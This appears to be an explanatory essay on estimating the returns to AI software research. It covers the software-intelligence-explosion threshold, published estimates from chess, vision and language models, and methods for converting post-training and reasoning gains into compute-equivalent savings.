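# Counting post-training and reasoning gains in estimates of the returns to AI software research

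## What is the returns parameter, and why does the value 1 matter?

The returns parameter, r, measures how much AI software improves as people put more research into it. Each time cumulative research effort (all the work done on the software so far) doubles, the software's quality doubles r times. If r is 2, for example, doubling that effort makes the software four times as good. Economists have estimated the same quantity for computer chips, crop yields and whole economies, often calling it "returns to research effort".

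The value of r matters more in AI because AI systems may one day do the research themselves. Better software would then mean a larger and more capable research staff, which would produce still better software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if this loop ran on a fixed stock of hardware. They call sustained acceleration a "software intelligence explosion." In their model, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

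### What counts as software

Software progress means getting more out of the same computing power ("compute") through better algorithms, data and training methods. A standard example is the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

Researchers mostly measure this progress by how much training compute it saves. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with a third of the compute, a developer who uses as much compute as before gets the effect of three times as much. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which is five years older. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better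 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so its effective compute was much higher.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the original GPT-3 had little training beyond this. Post-training is whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, as when OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into the conversational ChatGPT. Some authors, including Eth and Davidson, also count prompting and "scaffolding" as post-training. Scaffolding is the surrounding code that lets a model use tools such as a web browser. Reasoning training is a kind of post-training that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, by having it attempt problems and learn from whether its attempts succeeded.

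Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model, including the compute for the text it produces while thinking. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

### The law of motion

Most work on r rests on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of ideas in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units, it reads:

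dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software. For example, if we set A to 1 for the methods of 2024, and the methods of 2025 need a third of the training compute to reach the same performance, then A has risen to 3. R is the research effort at a given moment, measured in researchers, compute for experiments, or a mix of the two. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises.

The exponent λ describes how research output changes as more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the work done in a day. In practice, output usually less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the economists' term for this, the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41 percent.

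The exponent β describes ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 1 and research effort stays flat, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles. If β is smaller, the growth rate falls less with each doubling.

Now suppose that software has been improving at a steady rate, by the same percentage every year. The right-hand side must then be constant, so growth in R^λ has to cancel growth in A^β exactly. A power of a growing quantity grows at the exponent times the original rate, which gives λ × (growth of R) = β × (growth of A), or

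λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of R

and this ratio is r. The growth rates are in log points per year, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If software improves fourfold in a year (1.39 log points) while research effort doubles (0.69), r is 2. The ratio agrees with the definition in terms of cumulative effort, because the running total of a steadily growing effort ends up growing at the same rate as the effort itself.

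Anyone with two growth rates can compute r without knowing λ or β separately. This is useful because, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) concede in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the available data aren't enough to determine each exponent individually. But the calculation depends on steady growth, and Ho and Whitfill suspect that growth may have accelerated with reasoning models.

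### When AI supplies the research

In the loop that Eth and Davidson have in mind, research effort is no longer an outside input. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Put that into the growth-rate equation and, again without the constant, it becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

When λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate climbs as the software improves. When λ is smaller, it falls. At exactly r = 1 the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems, and growth stays exponential. (Ord also writes r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. That quantity crosses 1 at the same point, but its other values generally differ from λ/β.)

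Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, two AIs need three months for it, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half. If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, it takes only a month and a half. Research gets harder in both versions, but because the workforce doubles each time, doublings slow down only if the work per doubling grows by more than a factor of two, and speed up if it grows by less.

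The same reasoning gives a rule for any r. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative research, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the work needed for each new doubling grows by that factor too. Twice as many AIs do the work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. With r = 3 that comes to 63 percent as long, and with r = 0.7 to about 35 percent longer. Starting from a first doubling of one month, as Eth and Davidson do, the sequences look like this:

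| r | Length of successive doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |

When the value is below 1, progress slows over time, but it can be very fast at first. Even the slowing case includes a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year.

These figures assume no duplicated effort (λ = 1). In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ at 0.5, each doubling would take 79 percent as long as the last for r = 3 and 16 percent longer than the last for r = 0.7. Both paths move closer to plain exponential growth, and the threshold stays at r = 1. Eth and Davidson expect duplication to be less of a problem for AI researchers than for people, because AI systems working in parallel can coordinate more easily.

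The safer reading of r > 1 is that progress would accelerate for a while. Taken literally, an r that stayed at 3 would send A to infinity in under three months, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and r has to fall eventually as software nears the physical limits of the hardware. He also points to the time it takes to go once round the loop, which would have to shrink towards zero for growth to approach a vertical asymptote. Chan and colleagues note that a single large training run can now take three months or more.

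Another weakness in the argument is that the published estimates for AI mostly track training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers doubles when the software takes half as much compute to run. Chan and colleagues point out that with training efficiency, the loop takes this form only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to it, an assumption that may well be wrong. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by counting any improvement in capability as a doubling if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. That is the right unit for the question, but nobody can measure progress in it yet.

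### More researchers, no more chips

So far R has stood for all research effort. On fixed hardware, AI labour grows as the software improves, but the stock of chips for experiments does not. The return that matters for a software intelligence explosion is therefore the return to cognitive labour alone, which is smaller than the return to all inputs together.

Ho and Whitfill work out the size of the discount using the Cobb-Douglas function, a simple way of combining two inputs:

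R = L^(1−ε) · K^ε

L is cognitive labour, K is experiment compute, and ε is the elasticity of research output with respect to compute, so one percent more compute yields ε percent more output. If K is fixed and L grows in step with A, R grows only as A^(1−ε), and the condition for acceleration becomes (1 − ε) · r > 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate ε at about 2/3 from the share of research money that OpenAI spends on compute. At that value, (1 − ε) · r is a third of r, so an r for all inputs would have to exceed 3 for labour alone to keep the loop accelerating. The two measures are easy to confuse when comparing papers, because Chan and colleagues use r for labour only, while Ho and Whitfill's λ/β refers to the combined input.

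Cobb-Douglas is a middle case, and the true relationship could lie on either side of it. If labour and compute are strong complements, extra AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, and no value of r is high enough. If they are substitutes, plentiful labour can stand in for experiments and the discount shrinks. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is true in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* According to Ho and Whitfill, they found that labour and compute are substitutes, unless one assumes that useful experiments have to be as large as frontier models, in which case they are very strong complements.

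Eth and Davidson are less worried about compute. They argue that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that research could shift towards fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting, which generally need little of it. Reasoning training fits this argument less well. Epoch AI's essay suggests that it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but probably matters a great deal at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. If so, researchers needed large models to find out whether the method was useful.

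### What goes into the numerator

Calculating any version of r requires a growth rate for A, which is usually estimated from pretraining. Eth and Davidson noted in March 2025 that the language-model efficiency studies they relied on covered base models, before any post-training. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still found that most estimates of r leave out gains made outside pretraining, even though reasoning training had by then become central to how the leading companies improve their models.

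The gap exists largely because developers publish little about how much compute their post-training uses. Without those figures, Epoch AI sees no reliable way to estimate a trend like the one for pretraining. But a company's headcount and research budget include the people and chips working on post-training, so dividing pretraining gains by the growth of those inputs counts all the research effort but only some of the gains it produced.

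## What do the published estimates measure?

Every estimate of r compares how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Published estimates range from about 0.8 to 4, but they are less comparable than they look because they cover different kinds of software and use different proxies for research effort.

### Chess and four other fields

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers record how much each update raises its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength, and they know how much extra computing time raises it. Erdil and colleagues could therefore convert each gain in strength into an equivalent reduction in compute, with about 99 Elo points corresponding to a doubling of efficiency. They measured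 research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

This gave about 250 data points between 2013 and 2024, enough to fit the law of motion to the engine's whole history. The estimated r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second would have given an r of 2.4, far above the fitted 0.83. The ratio is reliable only when growth has settled into a steady pace. If the amount of testing had stayed flat, the engine would still have improved, because cumulative effort would still have risen, and dividing by zero growth would have made r infinite. The same problem, in milder form, inflates the 2.4. At an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency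 growth of only about 19 percent. In the fitted model, the rest of the 55 percent comes from a fast early phase that fades.

Chess also has the best evidence that the chosen input mattered. A model in which testing has no effect on progress fits the data significantly worse (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues ran the same check on productivity in the whole US economy, the number of researchers made no significant difference. They caution that even the chess result may not show cause and effect, since developers may have run more tests when the engine already looked promising.

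For the other four fields, they had only an average rate of progress over a period of years:

- In computer vision, the training compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months from 2012 to 2022.
- In reinforcement learning, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn a task such as an Atari game halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019. This is "sample efficiency". It concerns game-playing agents, so it has no bearing on the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models.
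- Programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, doubled in efficiency every 2 years from 1997 to 2018. This figure is especially rough. Erdil and colleagues took a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and combined it with the usual two-year doubling for hardware.
- Programs for linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem, became 9 times as efficient from 1998 to 2018.

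In all four cases, research effort is the number of different authors publishing on the subject, according to the database OpenAlex.

One growth rate isn't enough to fit a curve, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They began with a wide range of values for r, centred on 1 and with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37, and narrowed it using the single observation. The central estimates were 1.4 for vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT and 1.1 for linear programming. For vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4.

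Each of these results lies between the simple ratio of growth rates and the starting value of 1. The vision result of 1.44 is almost identical to its ratio of 1.45. The correction that cut the chess figure by two-thirds needed a full time series. A single average can't show whether progress in vision was also in a fast early phase.

Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The central estimates of λ for the four fields run from 1.3 to 2.1, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output, whereas economists expect duplicated work to keep the increase smaller than that. Ho and Whitfill call λ values this high unrealistic but hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right.

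Researchers disagree about which field is the best guide. Epoch AI gives chess the most weight because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson consider vision more relevant because modern AI relies on deep learning and the chess engine mostly doesn't. However, the engine's largest single improvement, in 2020, came from adding a small neural network. Chess also has the advantage of measuring the compute needed to run the program, while the vision figure measures the compute needed for training. Reducing the compute needed to run an AI researcher allows more copies to run on the same hardware.

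### Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4

Eth and Davidson started from these figures and added a rough one for algorithms in general. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient per year over several decades. Over a similar period, the number of US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 percent a year, which makes r about 4. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt". Most programmers don't try to invent better algorithms, so their number may be a poor guide to how many people do.

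They then argued for two upward adjustments to r. The first is for post-training and for techniques that make a finished model run faster, both of which multiply the gains from better training algorithms. They thought this might raise r by up to a factor of 2, mainly because Anthropic had informally estimated that post-training was adding about as much each year as better algorithms were. The second is for new capabilities that don't show up as efficiency, which they thought could plausibly add another factor of 2, though they had no measurement to support this.

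Their final judgement was that r is "~1-4", with high uncertainty. This range is a best guess, not a statistical interval. They also didn't apply the adjustments in full, since doubling the vision estimate twice would already give 5.6. The range makes some allowance for post-training, unlike the measured estimates it builds on.

### Counting papers on language models

When Eth and Davidson wrote in March 2025, their only evidence on language models was what they had heard about a preliminary analysis at Epoch AI, which suggested an r at least as high as in vision. Ho and Whitfill published estimates for language models in November 2025, using two measures of research effort.

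Their first method repeats the Bayesian calculation. The output is the training efficiency of language models, and the input is the number of papers that OpenAlex files under both natural language processing and deep learning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the result as 1.89, with an interval of 1.07 to 3.21. This is the only measured estimate for an AI field whose whole interval lies above 1. The same list includes an estimate of 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden, and Tadepalli's own estimate for efficiency is 1.07.

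Papers are a weak proxy for research, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. A paper count leaves out ideas that come from other fields. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, an idea that draws heavily on computer vision. Paper counts also don't directly measure the people and chips that AI companies use to train models. The choice of proxy can change the estimate a good deal. For computer vision, Ho and Whitfill's paper counts give an r of 1.26, while Erdil and colleagues got 1.44 from author counts.

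### Counting staff and compute at OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill's second method looks at a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. With the Cobb-Douglas function from the previous section, the growth rate of research effort is a weighted average of the growth rates of experiment compute K and labour L. If g stands for a growth rate in log points per year, then

r = g(A) ÷ [ε · g(K) + (1−ε) · g(L)]

The calculation needs four numbers:

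- Software growth, g(A), is 1.1, or about threefold a year in training efficiency.
- Compute growth, g(K), is 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year, from OpenAI's annual spending on compute.
- Staff growth, g(L), is 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year, from its headcount.
- The elasticity of research output with respect to compute, ε, is 0.67. In a competitive market this should equal compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, Ho and Whitfill get about 75 percent. They use the average of the two.

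Research effort therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year, and

r = 1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

This is the return to labour and compute together. The return to labour alone is 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32, far below the threshold of 1.

The uncertainty about ε hardly affects the first of these results, since r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 as ε varies from 0.59 to 0.75. Over the same range, the labour-only figure falls from 0.40 to 0.23. The same discount for compute, a factor of about 3, lowers the paper-count estimate from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its interval would remain above 1. Ho and Whitfill's case against a software intelligence explosion therefore depends much more on the discount for compute than on the choice between counting papers and counting staff.

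Still, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of two before any discount. Both methods use the pretraining trend for language models as their measure of software, so most of the gap must come from the inputs. If software grows by 1.1 log points a year, an r of 1.89 implies that research effort grows by about 0.6 log points a year, and OpenAI's inputs grew twice as fast. Neither figure is clearly right. OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, and Ho and Whitfill expect that academic labour and compute have grown more slowly than OpenAI's own, so including them would raise r above 0.96.

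### Where the 1.1 comes from

The figure for software growth goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They gathered results for more than 400 language models and used the 231 for which they had enough information, dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next word in fixed texts from Wikipedia (the WikiText datasets) and the Penn Treebank, an older collection made up largely of news.

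Prediction error, or "loss", falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow. Ho and colleagues took a standard equation for this and added a term for the passage of time. In slightly simplified notation:

loss = a / (N · e^(n·t))^p + b / (D · e^(d·t))^q

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), D is the amount of training text, and t is the date in years. The constants a, b, p and q describe how the loss depends on N and D. The most important terms here are n and d, the yearly rates at which better methods make each parameter and each word of text more effective. If n is 0.5, for example, a model built a year later performs as if it had 1.65 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods alone make effective compute grow at the rate n + d.

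Ho and colleagues tested around 90 versions of this equation on data held back from the fitting. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 0.99 log points a year (0.58 to 1.85). Pooling the ten best versions gives a halving time of 7.8 months, or 1.07 log points a year, close to the 1.1 that Ho and Whitfill use.

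Ho and Whitfill give no interval for their estimate of 0.96. If OpenAI's inputs are held fixed and g(A) varies across Ho and colleagues' interval, r ranges from 0.5 to 1.6. The estimate is therefore compatible with values well below and well above 1, even if the inputs are correct.

The trend may also mix the effects of research and scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer accounts for about 20 percent of the gains from algorithms over nine years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers for models trained with 2023 levels of compute. In its experiments at a very small scale, all the tested innovations together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. If the benefit of an old idea grows with model size, some of what looks like steady software progress came from developers buying more chips,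 but estimates of r count it as a return to research.

### Why reasoning training doesn't show up

Ho and colleagues say they measured only pretraining. They excluded better fine-tuning, prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, and methods that let it search through possible answers. Extending their data to 2026 wouldn't capture gains from reasoning training, because of how their test works.

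To score a model on WikiText, a researcher feeds it a Wikipedia passage and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. The model isn't given a question or allowed to write anything, so the score doesn't measure the advantage a reasoning model gets from writing out a long chain of steps before it answers.

Suppose a company gives reasoning training to one copy of a pretrained model, which raises its score on a mathematics exam from 20 to 80 percent. If that copy and the original still give the same probabilities to the words of Wikipedia, they have the same loss, so the equation assigns them the same effective compute and the improvement adds nothing to g(A). Reasoning training would count only if it also made the model better at predicting encyclopedia text, which it doesn't reward.

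In Ho and Whitfill's second method, the periods also differ. The software trend covers 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models, while the growth in staff and compute covers 2022 to 2025 and includes the people and chips OpenAI used to build them. Using the older trend is safe if software progress has kept a constant pace, but Ho and colleagues' method is too coarse to check this over short periods. They tested for a change of pace at several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found a pronounced one only at the start of 2017, but they had too little data to rule out smaller changes.

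The table lists the estimates with intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile, except for chess, which has a 95 percent interval.

| Estimate | Output measured | Research input | Years | r | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Erdil and colleagues | Compute needed for a given playing strength | Tests per day | 2013–2024 | 0.83 (0.5–1.1) | Language models; developers' work other than testing |
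| Computer vision, Erdil and colleagues | Training compute for a given accuracy | Authors | 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | Language models; post-training; new capabilities |
| Reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues | Experience needed to learn a task | Authors | 2015–2019 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | Savings in compute; reasoning training of language models |
| SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues | Solver efficiency | Authors | 1997–2018 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | Machine learning |
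| Linear programming, Erdil and colleagues | Solver efficiency | Authors | 1998–2018 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | Machine learning |
| Algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson | Median gain in efficiency | US programming jobs and computer science degrees | Several decades | About 4 | Anything specific to AI |
| Overall judgement, Eth and Davidson | All AI software | Mixed | Mixed | 1–4 (a best guess) | The limit that fixed hardware puts on experiments |
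| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Pretraining efficiency | Papers | Trend from 2012–2023 | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Post-training and reasoning; ideas from other fields |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Pretraining efficiency | OpenAI's staff and compute | Trend from 2012–2023, inputs from 2022–2025 | 0.96 (about 0.32 for labour alone) | Post-training and reasoning; research outside OpenAI |

### Why researchers measured pretraining anyway

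The data needed to measure progress was available for pretraining. Ho and colleagues chose WikiText and the Penn Treebank because researchers had reported results on them for many years, which made it possible to compare a network from 2012 with a Transformer from 2023. Papers also often gave the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Multiplying these together, and then by six, gives a good approximation of the number of operations that training took. Even so, Ho and colleagues could use only about 60 percent of the models they had gathered.

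Gains from post-training are much harder to estimate than gains from pretraining. Reasoning training is only about two years old, too recent to show a trend like the one from 2012 to 2023. No single test measures progress in post-training the way next-word prediction does for pretraining, and a method that greatly improves a model's mathematics may do little for its conversation. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. Some improvements also have no natural scale. Eth and Davidson point out that ChatGPT was much better at conversation than the original GPT-3.5, but they see no obvious way to quantify that improvement.

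## How can a post-training gain be expressed as a saving in training compute?

Post-training raises a model's scores, but estimating r requires a growth rate for software. To convert one to the other, researchers work out how many times more pretraining compute would have raised the score by the same amount. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this factor the compute-equivalent gain. If an improved model scores as well as a model without the improvement that took five times as much compute to train, the gain is 5.

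### From a score to a factor

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a family of models that differ mainly in pretraining compute, and fit a curve f that gives the benchmark score for each amount of compute.
2. Apply the improvement to a model trained with compute C, and call its new score p.
3. Find the compute C′ at which the curve reaches that score, so that f(C′) = p.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples concerns a verifier, a second model that grades candidate solutions to maths problems. OpenAI had trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right. When people checked every step of the solutions instead, the score rose by about 8 percentage points. With the old kind of verifier, a model with about 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 20 points higher (72 percent instead of 52). If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points,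 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the gain is about 8, or 2.1 log points.

Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, is more realistic than a straight line. But it makes the estimated compute gain very sensitive to small differences in scores near the top. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4, and that a model scores 50 percent before reasoning training, which is odds of 1. If reasoning training raises the score to 80 percent, the odds are 4, so the gain is equivalent to 10 times as much compute. At 90 percent the gain would be 38 times, and at 95 percent about 130 times. The rise from 90 to 95 percent more than triples the estimate, though on a short exam it could be luck.

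A saving can also be measured in two ways. The method finds how much more compute the old approach would need to match the new one. The first section defined software progress the other way, as how much less compute the new approach needs to match the old one. Davidson and colleagues point out that the two answers agree only if the improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points without a technique and 20 points with it, and both approaches get the same score at some small scale. At ten times that compute, the old approach would need 10 times more compute to match the new one's score, but the new approach could match the old one's score with only about 3.2 times less.

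### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning before reasoning models

Davidson and colleagues collected published results on tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data, rather than running their own experiments. Often they had too few models to fit a curve, so they looked for a small improved model that beat a larger plain one. The gain is then at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's. The table shows some of their results.

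| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 in factual knowledge and maths; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times |
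| Prompting the model to reason step by step ("chain of thought") | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a verifier | Over 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in general science; over 67 in hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |
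| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 in following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains exceed a factor of 5. Epoch AI later summarized the work as finding that a single technique usually improves performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as pretraining, but this excludes human labour, which could be substantial. For example, training the verifier to check solutions step by step required 800,000 human labels.

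The very large figures mean less than they seem to. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 is based on which answers people preferred, and OpenAI had trained the model to produce answers that people prefer. For the fine-tuning on scientific text, Davidson and colleagues also fitted a straight line. When the model could take a majority vote over many attempts as well, the line implied a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 6 on an easier set. They considered some of these results implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line fit.

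Even the modest figures depend on which models the curve is fitted to. The estimate of 9 for chain of thought comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. It therefore scored lower than a model trained with that much compute should have, which made the prompting look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with other models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks, though most of these involved less maths. On an eighth, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, yet the calculated gain was 0.05, which would mean that chain of thought was extremely harmful. This happened because the larger model had done worse than the smaller one without chain of thought, so the fitted line sloped downwards.

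### Early reasoning models

In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to reasoning models, using a sigmoid as the curve. It chose the three benchmarks with the most data: GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and two maths tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME.

The calculation compares each reasoning model with a plain model. Companies rarely say which model they started from, so Epoch AI had to guess. It paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium and high effort, and o3 at high effort. For Anthropic, it paired the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without "extended thinking", a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers.

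On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to about a 9-fold increase in training compute. Across the model pairs and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from about 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central figure near 10-fold. Epoch AI thinks this gain is plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. It divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and found that the two effects contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, a total gain of 10 would split evenly into about 3.2 from each. Even the share credited to training includes some extra thinking, since with the setting off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Switching it on multiplied the output by another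 10 to 20. The method doesn't count the compute used for this extra output, and the next section discusses whether it should.

The compute for reasoning training matters less for these early models. Epoch AI thinks they took under 20 percent more training compute than their counterparts without reasoning training. The best public figure is for DeepSeek's R1. According to Epoch AI's *how far can reasoning models scale*, its reasoning training cost about $1 million, or roughly 20 percent of the cost of pretraining. Adding 20 percent to the compute would reduce a ninefold gain to 7.5-fold.

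The correction could be much larger for later models. The Decoder's *compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. Part of the improvement from o1 to o3 therefore came from scale, and only the rest could be software progress. If a company used as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining, a gain of 10 would shrink to 5.

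### How much gains differ between benchmarks

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain at its largest thinking budget was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The direction of the difference varied even between the two maths tests, as OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH.

Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning and plain models across the rest of its benchmark collection. About 10 percent of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, reasoning models scored at least 5 points higher. The benchmarks with little or no gain include GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Epoch AI didn't convert these score differences into compute.

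A likely reason is that developers can check a maths answer automatically but can't easily score a story. Epoch AI argued in an earlier essay on reasoning models that reinforcement learning works best when answers are easy to check, because the model then gets feedback on a huge number of attempts. By contrast, a robot arm may need minutes to try loading a dishwasher once, and judging a video edit takes an expert.

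This rule has exceptions. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing, on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers. But benchmark designers also like questions with answers that are easy to check, so these are far more common in benchmarks than in most jobs. A figure of 10 for maths and science exams therefore probably overstates the gain for AI's work as a whole. If half of all tasks gained a factor of 10 and the other half gained nothing, the geometric mean would be a factor of 3.2.

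### Checking the pairs against newer data

Nobody appears to have published a compute-equivalent gain for a model released in 2026. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have released data that help to check Epoch AI's guesses about the older models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) published the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models.

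Reinforcement learning doesn't affect this loss, so o1 and GPT-4o should have the same value if OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model, and they do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists these figures for OpenAI, along with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
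| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI had considered the pairing of o3 with GPT-4o its most speculative, since OpenAI might have started from GPT-4.1 instead. The losses of o3 and GPT-4o are close enough to make the pairing plausible. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses. This doesn't prove that the models in each pair share a base, because two separate training runs can end at the same loss, but clearly different losses would have been evidence against it.

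The same figures allow a rough estimate of the gain on a broad index instead of three exams. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 had more pretraining and scored 10 points higher, while o1 scored 15.5 points higher and o3 22 points higher. The ratio of compute between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 isn't public. If GPT-4.5 had 5 times as much effective compute, and the index rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase, o1's gain is equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 5^(15.5/10), or about 12, and o3's to multiplying it by about 35. If the ratio was 10, the multiples would be about 35 and 160. The estimates of 12 and 35 fit Epoch AI's range, but one comparison between non-reasoning models is too little to establish how much the index rises with compute.

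### When the curve is wrong

A curve fitted to several generations of models also reflects improvements in pretraining methods. Suppose each generation uses 10 times as much compute as the last, its methods are 3 times as efficient, and it scores 20 points higher. The curve attributes all 20 points to the tenfold increase in compute, but with unchanged methods they would have required a thirtyfold increase. If a reasoning model scores 20 points above its plain counterpart, the curve would put its gain at 10, when the true figure is 30. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low for this reason.

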